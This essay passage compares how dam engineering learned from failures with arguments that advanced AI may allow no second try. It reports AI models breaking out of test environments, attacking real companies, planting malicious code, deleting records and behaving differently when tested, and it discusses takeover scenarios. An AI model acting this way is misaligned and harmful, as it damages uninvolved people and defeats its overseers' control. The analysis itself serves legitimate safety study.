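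The state regulators' association drew the comparison in *1928 Dam Failure* (2018) and found overconfidence, too little review, missed warning signs and misunderstood geology in both cases. Its president, Jon Garton, said the profession as a whole had known enough both times, but that the people responsible had not applied the knowledge.

Edenville Dam in Michigan, an earthfill dam from the 1920s, failed in May 2020 after heavy rain. The federal regulator had revoked its licence in 2018 because the owner had not enlarged the spillways, and the state had taken over regulation. But the dam broke before the lake reached the crest. The independent investigators concluded in 2022 that loose, wet sand in the downstream slope had suddenly lost its strength through static liquefaction. In this process, the grains collapse into a tighter packing faster than the water between them can escape, so the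 pore pressure jumps and the effective stress almost disappears. Engineers knew static liquefaction well from mine-waste dams but had seldom looked for it in dams that store water. About 10,000 people left in time, and nobody died.

Mining companies have been slower to learn from their own failures. They store wet waste, called tailings, behind dams that they often raise in stages, sometimes partly on top of the waste. The Fundão dam at Mariana, Brazil, collapsed in 2015 and killed about 20 people. According to The Chemical Engineer's *The Forgotten and the Dammed*, the risk expert Lindsay Newland Bowker then warned that all 144 of Brazil's large tailings dams were in significant danger. In January 2019 another tailings dam failed near Brumadinho, in the same state, and killed about 270. UNDRR's *Dam Failure*, a United Nations summary, counts it as the region's fifth tailings dam disaster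 in 18 years. A global standard followed in 2020, but compliance is voluntary. *Rates and Causes of Tailings Dam Failures* found that failure rates have fallen since 2000 everywhere except Brazil. Rana adds that failures have on average become larger and more polluting. In February 2025 a tailings dam at a copper mine in Zambia released acidic waste that reached the Kafue, one of the country's main rivers.

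Floods are now the main danger to water-storage dams. According to ICOLD, about 70 percent of the failures since 2000 happened during floods, whereas none of the four disasters was simply a case of too much water for the spillway. Many older dams have spillways that are too small because their designers had little flood data, and floods are growing in many regions.

The deadliest recent case was of this kind. On the night of 10 September 2023, a storm overwhelmed two embankment dams built in the 1970s above the Libyan city of Derna. The flood killed more people than the four earlier disasters combined, at least 4,000 and perhaps more than 11,000. Engineers had reported damage to the dams in the 1990s. Repairs began in 2010 but stopped the following year when war broke out. In 2022 the Libyan hydrologist Abdelwanees Ashoor warned in a paper that a flood as large as the one in 1959 would probably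 destroy one of the dams, and he called for immediate maintenance. Libya had two rival governments at the time, and neither completed the repairs.

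## Why the field survived its failures and could learn from them

A broken dam can release only the water behind it, and the hills keep that water in its own valley. Unlike an epidemic, the flood does not multiply as it travels. It loses depth and speed as it spreads, and it is over within hours or days. The flood that struck Derna, for example, ended in the Mediterranean.

At St. Francis, about 47 million cubic metres of water ran some 84 kilometres to the Pacific, and the lake had emptied long before morning. The flood slowed and became less deadly as it travelled. Its front covered the first 2.2 kilometres at about 27 kilometres an hour but averaged about 15 over the whole route. According to Rogers, the flood killed 126 of the 129 people living at the power station below the dam and 84 of the 140 workers at a construction camp farther on. In the towns of the lower valley it reached only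 the low-lying districts. The official toll of 432 left out an unknown number of Mexican farm workers.

Vajont killed about 2,000 people, fewer than one in a million of those then alive. The disaster was nearly total for the town of Longarone, but Italy's courts and universities kept working, as did engineers elsewhere. In this sense Vajont was a bounded failure, because society could still investigate it and try again. A terminal failure would leave nobody able to learn from it or correct anything.

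### How large a bounded failure can be

Mosul Dam, on the Tigris in northern Iraq, can hold 11.1 billion cubic metres of water, more than 200 times as much as St. Francis. It stands partly on gypsum, which dissolves in water, so crews have pumped grout into the foundation since the dam opened in 1986. Sealing one leak tends to move the seepage somewhere else. Most of the grouting stopped in 2014, when the armed group Islamic State seized the area, and by early 2016 the US government was warning that the dam might collapse.

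A US embassy fact sheet, quoted by the Center for Climate & Security (2016), estimated that 500,000 to 1.47 million people in the most dangerous areas probably would not survive the flood unless they evacuated. Fortune (2016) repeated the figures without that condition, which made an estimate of people in danger read like a forecast of deaths. Engineers at the dam told the magazine that they had seen no tangible evidence of a coming collapse.

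*Impact of flood by a possible failure of the Mosul dam* (Annunziato, Andredakis and Probst, 2016), from the European Commission's research centre, gives the most detailed picture of such a flood. It simulates a sudden breach with the lake full. In the simulation, the water reaches the city of Mosul, 69 kilometres downstream, in less than two hours and rises to 26 metres. It takes about three days to reach central Baghdad, where it is at most 8 metres deep. The flood affects more than 6 million people, about 16 percent of Iraq's population, including over half a million in places where the water rises above 5 metres.

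These were quick calculations on a coarse map, and the population data did not include people displaced by the war. The assumption of a sudden breach also affects the results. Al-Nedawi, Khattawi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Impact of Mosul Dam Failure on Downstream Flooding*, started with the lake 11 metres lower, at its present operating level, and found that the flood would take 11 hours to reach Mosul. Annunziato and colleagues had calculated two and a half hours for the same lake level. Much of the gap probably comes from how each team represented the breach. The difference in arrival time could determine who in Mosul survives, because the water becomes much shallower about 4 kilometres from the river, and most people could walk that far if warned. UNDP's *Mosul Dam Emergency Preparedness Plan* describes United Nations support for an alert system in Iraq, but still puts the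 feared death toll above 500,000.

Operators can also make the worst case less severe by storing less water. When Annunziato and colleagues lowered the lake by 30 metres in their simulation, the volume released fell from 9.1 to 1.7 billion cubic metres and the number of people affected to 2.2 million. Iraq chose a smaller reduction, lowering the maximum level by 11 metres in 2003, and the dam has since had repairs and more grouting.

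Even 1.47 million deaths would be about one in 5,000 of the people alive in 2016. Iraq might take decades to recover, but engineers elsewhere could study the failure. China kept building dams after Banqiao and neighbouring dams failed in August 1975, killing at least 26,000 people and by some estimates more than 170,000.

### When one failure ends the series

Suppose that each use of some technology carries a 5 percent chance of a terminal failure, independent of the other uses. The chance of surviving twenty tries is then

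0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36 percent. After fifty tries it is 8 percent. The twenty-first try is as dangerous as the first, because no failure has made it safer. If one of the first twenty had failed, there would be no twenty-first.

According to ICOLD, about 1.7 percent of the 2,220 large dams built between 1901 and 1925, or 38, failed within five years. If any one of those failures had been enough to end the field, its chance of surviving the period would have been 0.983²²²⁰, or roughly 3 in 100 million billion. Instead, engineers could examine the wreckage, and later dams failed far less often.

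Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, call risks of total, irrecoverable loss "ruin" problems, after the gambler who loses everything and cannot keep playing. They argue that anyone who keeps taking a small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, and that evidence of the danger comes too late to help. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for local harm that people can recover from, but not for ruin, because they treat its harm as infinite.

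Their first claim fails if the risk shrinks fast enough. If engineers could cut the 5 percent risk by a tenth after every try, to 4.5 percent, then 4.05 and so on, they would have a 64 percent chance of surviving twenty tries and about a 60 percent chance of surviving any number. But they would have to learn how to make those cuts from something other than terminal failures. The infinite cost is harder to defend, because it rules out every action with any chance of ruin and doesn't help someone whose every option carries some.

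Deciding which technologies belong in this class also takes judgment. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops and leave out nuclear energy, whose possible harm they consider more limited and better understood.

The history of engineering can mislead people about the risk of terminal failure. Dams, bridges and aircraft all became safer through failure, but every field known to have matured this way had failures it could survive. If one had ended in a terminal failure, nobody would be left to write its history. Survivors see a past without terminal failures whether the risk was negligible or large, so that past should not reassure them much. The success of dam engineering is therefore weak evidence about any technology whose failures might be terminal, as some people fear of advanced AI.

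A milder form of this selection affects individual technologies. Only 14 Concorde supersonic airliners entered service. After one crashed near Paris in 2000, the authorities grounded the rest for more than a year, and the airlines retired them in 2003. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that Concorde had made only about 50,000 flights, so a single crash made it roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. Supersonic passenger travel ended, so it is missing from the list of fields that matured through failure.

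### What learning needed besides survival

A field that survives a failure can learn from it, but won't necessarily do so. The four dam disasters also had other features that made them easier to learn from, though not all four had them to the same degree.

| | St. Francis | Malpasset | Vajont | Teton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar structures | The Hollywood dam, a near copy | Many arch dams without drains | Other reservoirs below unstable slopes | Other Bureau dams with poorly filtered cores |
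| Surviving evidence | Concrete blocks, a gauge record, a severed power line | The hole in the abutment, but not the wedge that left it | Records of the creep; debris hides much of the sliding surface | The left side of the dam, but not the part that failed first |
| Freedom to publish | A public inquest and a state report | Court experts and university researchers | Researchers in several countries | An independent panel |
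| Power to impose change | The state engineer, from 1929 | A state committee, from 1966 | No single authority | The president and the Bureau itself |

Downer's comparison of jetliners and nuclear reactors shows why engineers can learn more from failures when many similar machines are in use. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day, manufacturers change the basic design slowly, and investigators trace crashes to details that engineers can then correct. In 2011 there were only about 400 commercial reactors, of many types, each adapted to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts could argue that the accidents had little bearing on plants elsewhere.

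Dams resemble reactors more than jetliners because no two valleys are alike, and Bellport could treat Fontenelle's trouble as a peculiarity of its abutment. But dams share a small set of mechanisms of failure. Londe's method applies to any block of rock with water behind it, and the lesson of Vajont helped at the Downie Slide although the slopes and dams were different. Dam engineers also had a lower standard to meet. American regulators expect a critical aircraft system to run for a billion hours between failures, or more than 114,000 years, so only a huge fleet can show whether it does. Engineers worked out roughly why Teton failed by studying that one failure. For the lesson to be useful, other dams had to face the same danger, but they did not have to be copies of Teton.

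It also helped that the laws governing water and rock do not change when engineers discover them. A drain that relieves pore pressure today will still relieve it in fifty years if crews keep it clean. Even the shifting leaks at Mosul follow these laws. When grout blocks one path, water takes the next easiest, as an engineer would expect from Darcy's law. Doctors have a harder task because bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs that kill them, so a good remedy can stop working. Medicine has made progress anyway, so fixed laws are not strictly necessary for learning.

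Engineers could learn from these failures without knowing the exact sequence of events, provided they had enough evidence to identify the kind of failure. The investigators of St. Francis and Teton drew sound lessons without knowing exactly how either failure had begun. Malpasset required more evidence, because engineers needed rock to test and the shape of the hole left by the failure to see which block had moved.

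Publishing a lesson spreads it beyond the people who happen to receive a memorandum and lets others correct mistakes. The Corps learned from Fontenelle without publishing anything, but the Bureau's designers, who most needed the diagnosis, never saw it. Rogers could challenge the official account of St. Francis more than sixty years later because so much of the evidence was available.

Knowledge also has to reach someone who can act on it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, controlling a danger takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. When Ashoor warned about the Derna dams, none of these was sufficient. Legal authority was not always essential, however. After Malpasset, many owners drained their arch dams because they did not want to lose them. After Vajont, no regulator had worldwide reach and there was no cheap remedy,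 which may be one reason guidance on reservoir slopes took so long.

The field also got feedback quickly, because dam failures tend to come early, often while the designers are still working on other dams. Morone and Woodhouse (1988) explain in *Averting Catastrophe* that trial and error works badly when mistakes affect huge areas, cannot be undone or take years to show. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.

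But quick feedback can still be expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* reports that the British historian of science David Collingridge considered a decision easy to correct only if people could discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it at little cost. By that standard, large dams are poorly suited to learning by trial and error.

### Petroski and learning without disaster

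Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, popularised the idea that engineering advances through failure. The computer scientist Alex Groce traces Petroski's interest to 1981, when walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and a neighbour asked how such a thing could happen. In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985), Petroski wrote that design has as its "first and foremost objective the obviation of failure". A designer has to imagine each way a structure might break and design against it. Designers can learn some of those ways from past failures, which also guard against overconfidence.

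The dam failures support the point about overconfidence. Coyne had never had a dam fail before Malpasset, and neither had the Bureau before Teton. But a dam's survival shows only that its strength has exceeded its load so far, and the margin could still be small.

People conclude from Petroski's work that engineers should study how things fail, which hardly anyone disputes. Some also conclude that engineers need actual disasters to make progress. *Success and Failure in Engineering* (2012), a Northwestern Engineering report on one of his lectures, comes close to this second view when it calls being wrong not only inevitable but vital. Yet some of Petroski's own examples involve no disaster. MIT Technology Review's *The Engineers Multifaceted World* mentions his account of the aluminium drinks can, whose shape engineers refined by pressurising cans in machines until they burst.

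Reviewers have also found gaps in Petroski's account. Groce admires the books but thinks they offer few technical ideas to software engineers, and probably few to civil engineers. According to *No Success Like Failure*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *To Engineer Is Human* mostly left out the human side of failure, which Petroski took up 25 years later in *To Forgive Design*. If Peck was right about how much non-technical causes matter, this was a serious omission for dams.

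A deeper objection is that analysis, experiments and near-misses can teach the same lessons with less harm. Morone and Woodhouse asked why chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They found that regulators had often guarded against the worst outcomes in advance, favoured caution, and tested for dangers instead of waiting for experience to reveal them. Biologists had carried out thousands of gene-splicing experiments without any known harm to health. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the country might have been lucky, or that some of the damage might not have appeared yet. Their study shows that a society can take precautions before a disaster, but it is weaker evidence that the precautions prevented one.

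Tests have their own weakness, which Downer calls the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles reality in every way that matters, and engineers may not know all of those ways. Pressure tests on the Comet, an early jet airliner, did not reveal that its cabin would crack at the corners of the square windows, and two aircraft were lost before investigators found out. Ghetti's model of Vajont had the same fault, and its result made the operators more confident.

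Near-misses avoid this problem because they happen to real structures. They are also more common than disasters, as Miedema's figures for internal erosion show. Dams have many near-misses partly because they often leak or move before they break, and because operators can sometimes lower the lake in time, as they did at Zeuzier. A technology that went straight from normal operation to disaster would offer fewer chances to learn.

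On the whole, the dam record supports the objection to the stronger reading of Petroski. Much of the knowledge that could have prevented the four disasters already existed, and the disasters mainly created the will to act on it. People had argued for years for the registration of engineers in California, the inspection of non-federal dams and more caution with fractured rock at the Bureau, but each change came only after a dam had failed.

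## The argument that some AI failures would allow no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot handle existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People would have to foresee such a danger and act before it struck. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord added that societies may have to pay for precautions before they are sure the danger is real.

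The lack of a second try matters only if the first has a reasonable chance of going wrong, so it does not by itself show that a particular technology is dangerous. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker will learn nothing from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. The dispute about AI is over how likely the first try is to go wrong.

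### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gave the best-known version of the argument in June 2022. It concerns alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. His reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. A capable enough AI system could kill or disempower everyone if it was misaligned. It might copy itself onto other computers, for example, or pay people to make something dangerous without telling them what it was.
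2. Somebody will build such a system. One company can choose to stop at weaker ones, but hardware and methods spread. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.
3. Developers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to do this. They cannot let a system take over the world, mark its behaviour as wrong and train it again.
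4. The dangerous system will differ from the ones in the experiments. Greater ability gives it more options, so new faults may appear and old ones may return.
5. Developers therefore need methods that they have worked out on weak systems to hold, the first time, on a system that could kill them.

Yudkowsky calls that occasion the first critical try. He does not think alignment is impossible. He wrote that people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked if they had unlimited retries.

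The first step of the argument has to explain why a misaligned system would do so much harm. The usual explanation, which Carlsmith (2021) examines in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is that power helps with almost any goal, so a highly capable system with the wrong goals would have an incentive to take power from people. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Problem*, an introduction from MIRI. They expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in every ability.

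Yudkowsky illustrates the fourth step with money. Someone who looks after ten dollars honestly may still steal a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to win would pass every test that is safe to run. He also suggests that about half of a superintelligence's faults might first appear after AI systems have begun to deceive their developers, who would then be looking for new faults in systems that hide them.

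Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a gap between the time before an AI system could kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can still study and correct the system before that point, but their methods must already work once it is reached.

### Space probes and the Maginot Line

In 2026 Yudkowsky made the case again with examples from engineering and war. He also proposed a new name, the Irretrievability Problem, because he thought critics kept misunderstanding the old one.

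Mars Observer, an American probe that cost $813 million, lost contact with Earth after 11 months in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded. NASA's engineers knew the physics, had experience of earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

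The Viking 1 Mars lander shows that a way of making corrections can itself break. NASA built the lander to accept new software by radio, and in November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another update. A developer who plans to correct a misaligned AI system by retraining it or switching it off also needs the means of doing so to keep working.

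France built the Maginot Line after 1929 to stop a sudden German invasion. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had thought possible, and France fell before it could build anything better. Yudkowsky uses the case to answer people who say that AI developers will get many tries, because a country can survive losing many battles but can lose the war only once.

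These cases show that competent people with good theories can fail at a first attempt, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Viking 1 was the first American spacecraft to land on Mars, and it worked there for six years. The Maginot Line is an ambiguous example too, because the German attack was also a single try, and it succeeded.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but complained that Yudkowsky often slid between this and the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejected. Researchers can, for instance, build small models of alignment failures and try to work out what happens inside an AI system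 instead of judging it by its behaviour. They can also study deception deliberately before it becomes dangerous. Christiano argued that if they fail to solve deception they are lost anyway, and if they succeed they can see and study the remaining faults.

In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agreed that talk of a first critical try downplays trial and error on non-critical tries. He added that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their methods.

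Yudkowsky had in fact written in 2022 that developers could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. What he doubts is that it will be enough. Suppose a dangerous system could go fatally wrong in ten independent ways, and experiments give developers a 90 percent chance of having dealt with each. Their chance of having dealt with all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 percent. If the experiments are good enough to raise 90 percent to 99, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Real faults would not be independent, and one good method might remove several at once, so these numbers only illustrate the dispute. Christiano can be right that experiments teach a great deal while Yudkowsky is right that the first critical try would probably fail.

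Christiano was more worried about institutions. A company can build a valuable AI product without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure will not force it to solve the problem in time. He thought this made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affected the scientific one much less. Peck had similarly distinguished between the technical and non-technical causes of bad dams.

### Where trial and error breaks down

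Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) calls this loop iterative design and argues that people will probably survive if developers can align AI this way. Most of the danger therefore lies in cases where the loop fails, and Wentworth wants research to concentrate on those. The loop could fail because AI systems become much more capable in one jump, or because a fault stays hidden until it is too late.

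*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects that people are bad at solving problems by reasoning alone, because each step introduces small errors and a long chain of reasoning becomes worthless unless somebody checks it against the world. On this view, researchers should spend their effort on making trial and error work where it would otherwise fail.

The dam record weakens Wentworth's premise that people will probably fix a problem they can see and survive. The Bureau of Reclamation knew what had gone wrong at Fontenelle, but its Teton dam still failed. If AI companies behave like the Bureau, much of the danger could come from cases where trial and error was possible but nobody acted on the result. The two approaches are also less opposed than their titles suggest, because a fault that is hidden today might become visible with better instruments, as water pressure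 in rock did after Malpasset.

### What makes a try critical

Carlsmith (2024) ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then people are safe because the systems are too weak, but afterwards human safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations of this kind.

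| What would be enough for a takeover | Prospects of avoiding that situation |
|---|---|
| One AI system acts alone | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
| Several systems coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Many systems seize power separately within a short time | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them does not prevent it |
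| Many systems seize power separately over a long time | Easier than over a short time, because people can notice and correct each case |

He thinks people should try to ensure that no single system ever has such an advantage. But the defenders against a superhuman hacker, for example, would probably include other AI systems, which might be able to overpower humanity if they all worked together. They might not need to agree on a plan, because a war could give many of them an opportunity at once. Companies also run many copies of the same model, so a fault in one copy is likely to exist in the others.

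The analysis also shows that developers may not recognize a critical try when they reach it. A more powerful system may later put everyone at risk again.

Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing. They do this by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. Two months before the first landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the moon's surface and came back. The question for AI is whether developers can rehearse that closely without taking the real risk.

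### Steam engines

Some researchers think alignment could be fairly easy. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard it might be, from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has written that if developers only have to train away easily detectable bad behaviour, the problem is near the easy end of the scale and they can solve it.

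Thomas Savery patented his steam pump in 1698, more than a century before there was a science of thermodynamics. Engineers improved steam engines by building them, seeing how they failed and rebuilding them. If alignment is similar, developers may not need a deep theory of how AI systems work before they can make them safe.

But steam engineers could recover from their mistakes. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, and he is said to have crashed it into a wall. Engineers had seventy years of experience with pumps, but pumps stay in place, so nobody had had a reason to think about brakes. The crash was minor, so later engineers could correct the design. If it had allowed no second try, even a problem this easy to fix would have ended the field.

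The steam engine was therefore easy for people who had many tries, but the comparison doesn't show how easy it would have been with one. Under Hubinger's condition, every serious fault is easy to detect in weaker systems and the remedy also works in stronger ones, so developers would have solved the problem before the critical try. They would still have to take the time to apply the remedy, and a company racing its competitors might not.

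### Christiano's forecast

Despite his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano thinks the danger is large. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

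He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if everyone survived, a takeover would be a terminal failure because nobody could correct it.

In an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano judged the risk over the following year alone to be closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within that year if nobody slowed down. These figures are one expert's judgment, whereas ICOLD's failure rates come from counting past cases.

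His position is consistent with his writing in 2022, when he already expected that companies could build dangerous systems without having solved alignment and that governments might respond badly. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, he wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

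### Does the danger arrive gradually?

Christiano argued in 2022 that developers train AI systems continuously as they become more capable, so alignment methods would not have to keep working through a single large jump in capability. He also argued that before any system could overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones would have sped up research, including on alignment. Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

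A gradual change can still be fast. Christiano wrote in 2022 that AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition within years, perhaps months. He has used "slow takeoff" to mean that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports hearing from him that he now gives a slow takeoff only a 40 percent chance. This report is second-hand but consistent with the short timescales in his lectures.

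Learning from failures depends on how quickly people can correct faults compared with how quickly conditions change. The lake at Malpasset rose over years, yet the last survey still reached the authorities too late to help. For AI, the useful evidence would be how much dangerous abilities increase from one model to the next and how long developers take to find and fix a fault. If a fix takes six months and a much stronger model arrives every three months, each correction will come two models late. Small increases and quick fixes over several generations would support Christiano's view, although AI that speeds up its own development could change the pace with little warning.

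### Could one system do terminal harm before anyone stopped it?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on technical progress. They announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks, including the prospect of self-improving AI. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. They favour many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and consider resilience the most neglected.

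*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species. If this view is right, the first step of Yudkowsky's argument is too quick, because intelligence alone does not give a system control over armies, factories or power stations. People have to hand over that control, and they usually do so slowly.

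Slow adoption protects well against an AI system that waits for permission, but less well against one that acts without it. A hospital may take ten years to change its procedures, but a system that breaks into its computers does not have to wait for that. The system would still need computing power and probably money and human helpers, and acquiring them takes time and leaves traces. Christiano thinks it could find the helpers. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which he described how an AI system might recruit allies, play groups with conflicting aims against each other and leave the public unsure whether the AI, a company or the government was to blame. A government might then hesitate to shut it down.

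Resilience could limit the damage from an AI failure, much as lowering the lake behind Mosul Dam reduces the flood that a breach would cause, but it does not make misalignment less likely. To find out how much protection it gives, companies and governments could run exercises that measure how long they take to detect an AI system running without permission on outside computers, and whether they can remove every copy. Other tests could measure how much money and computing power a system can obtain without human help. If defenders detected the system within hours and reliably removed it, that would be evidence for Kapoor and colleagues' view, at least for systems of that strength. Failure against present systems would suggest that defenders would also fail against stronger ones.

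### Do tests on weaker systems transfer?

Yudkowsky's argument depends most on the claim that lessons from safe tests may not carry over. The results of the model test at Vajont did not carry over because the engineers had assumed the wrong kind of landslide. AI adds a further difficulty because, unlike gravel in a scale model, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and Gibbs reports his claim that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

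Current training methods may add to the problem. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now regard the method as a temporary fix, because it rewards a system for scoring well rather than for helping people. If they are right, a high test score is weak evidence about the system's goals.

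Researchers can still test whether an alignment method that works on one model also works on the next, more capable one. They could publish a prediction of how well it will work and then check it. They could also train a hidden fault into a model and see whether colleagues who do not know about it can find it, especially when the model behaves differently under test. Tools that examine the inside of a model would be particularly useful if they kept working as models became better at recognising tests. Repeated success would make Christiano's case much stronger, while a method that worked on five models and failed on the sixth would support Yudkowsky's.

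Every such result would come from a system that could not yet cause a terminal failure, so applying it to one that could would still be an extrapolation. The more closely the final rehearsals resembled the real situation, the smaller that extrapolation would be. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether developers could start with a fairly capable AI system that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it accepts correction fully. Its author still thinks that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

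Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they become more capable. People would then have to judge the work of systems whose alignment they had tested only when the systems were less capable.

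## What AI failures so far show about learning from them

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed environment during an evaluation. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after another AI company it affected. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission, and in August it found a fourth.

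All four cases happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional organisation's computers. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September Anthropic published a longer analysis of the four cases.

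| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public code library, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts at unrelated organisations | Tested the evidence and misread it, but later recognised its mistake and stopped |
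| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the fictional target's name, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a fifth case on 4 August. Its testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

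### What limited the damage

Engineers know how much water a reservoir will hold before they build the dam. The harm an AI system can do depends largely on its abilities, which developers measure only after training it, and even then only partly.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August assessment of this danger. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

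Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also starts from what its models cannot do, claiming first that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly as models grow. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low".

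The Malpasset dam held back a partly filled lake for five years, which showed little about the strength of its left abutment. If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is equally weak evidence that AI models are aligned. AI capabilities are also rising, as the water did at Malpasset. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

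Safeguards could have stopped the break-ins. The testers wanted to measure the models' full ability, so they ran them without the cyberattack filters that Anthropic builds into its released products. Anthropic later checked the three main cases and found that the filters in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and that those in its coding tool would have blocked two. This is encouraging, although filters may do worse on incidents their makers have not already seen.

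Ordinary obstacles helped less. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account and failed to find the money for one. This delayed the model, but it found a way to register without a number.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

The Opus 4.6 break-in happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model writes and does, but missed a batch in which the model had internet access. Staff found this batch while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case of similar severity.

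Other faults also lasted for months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

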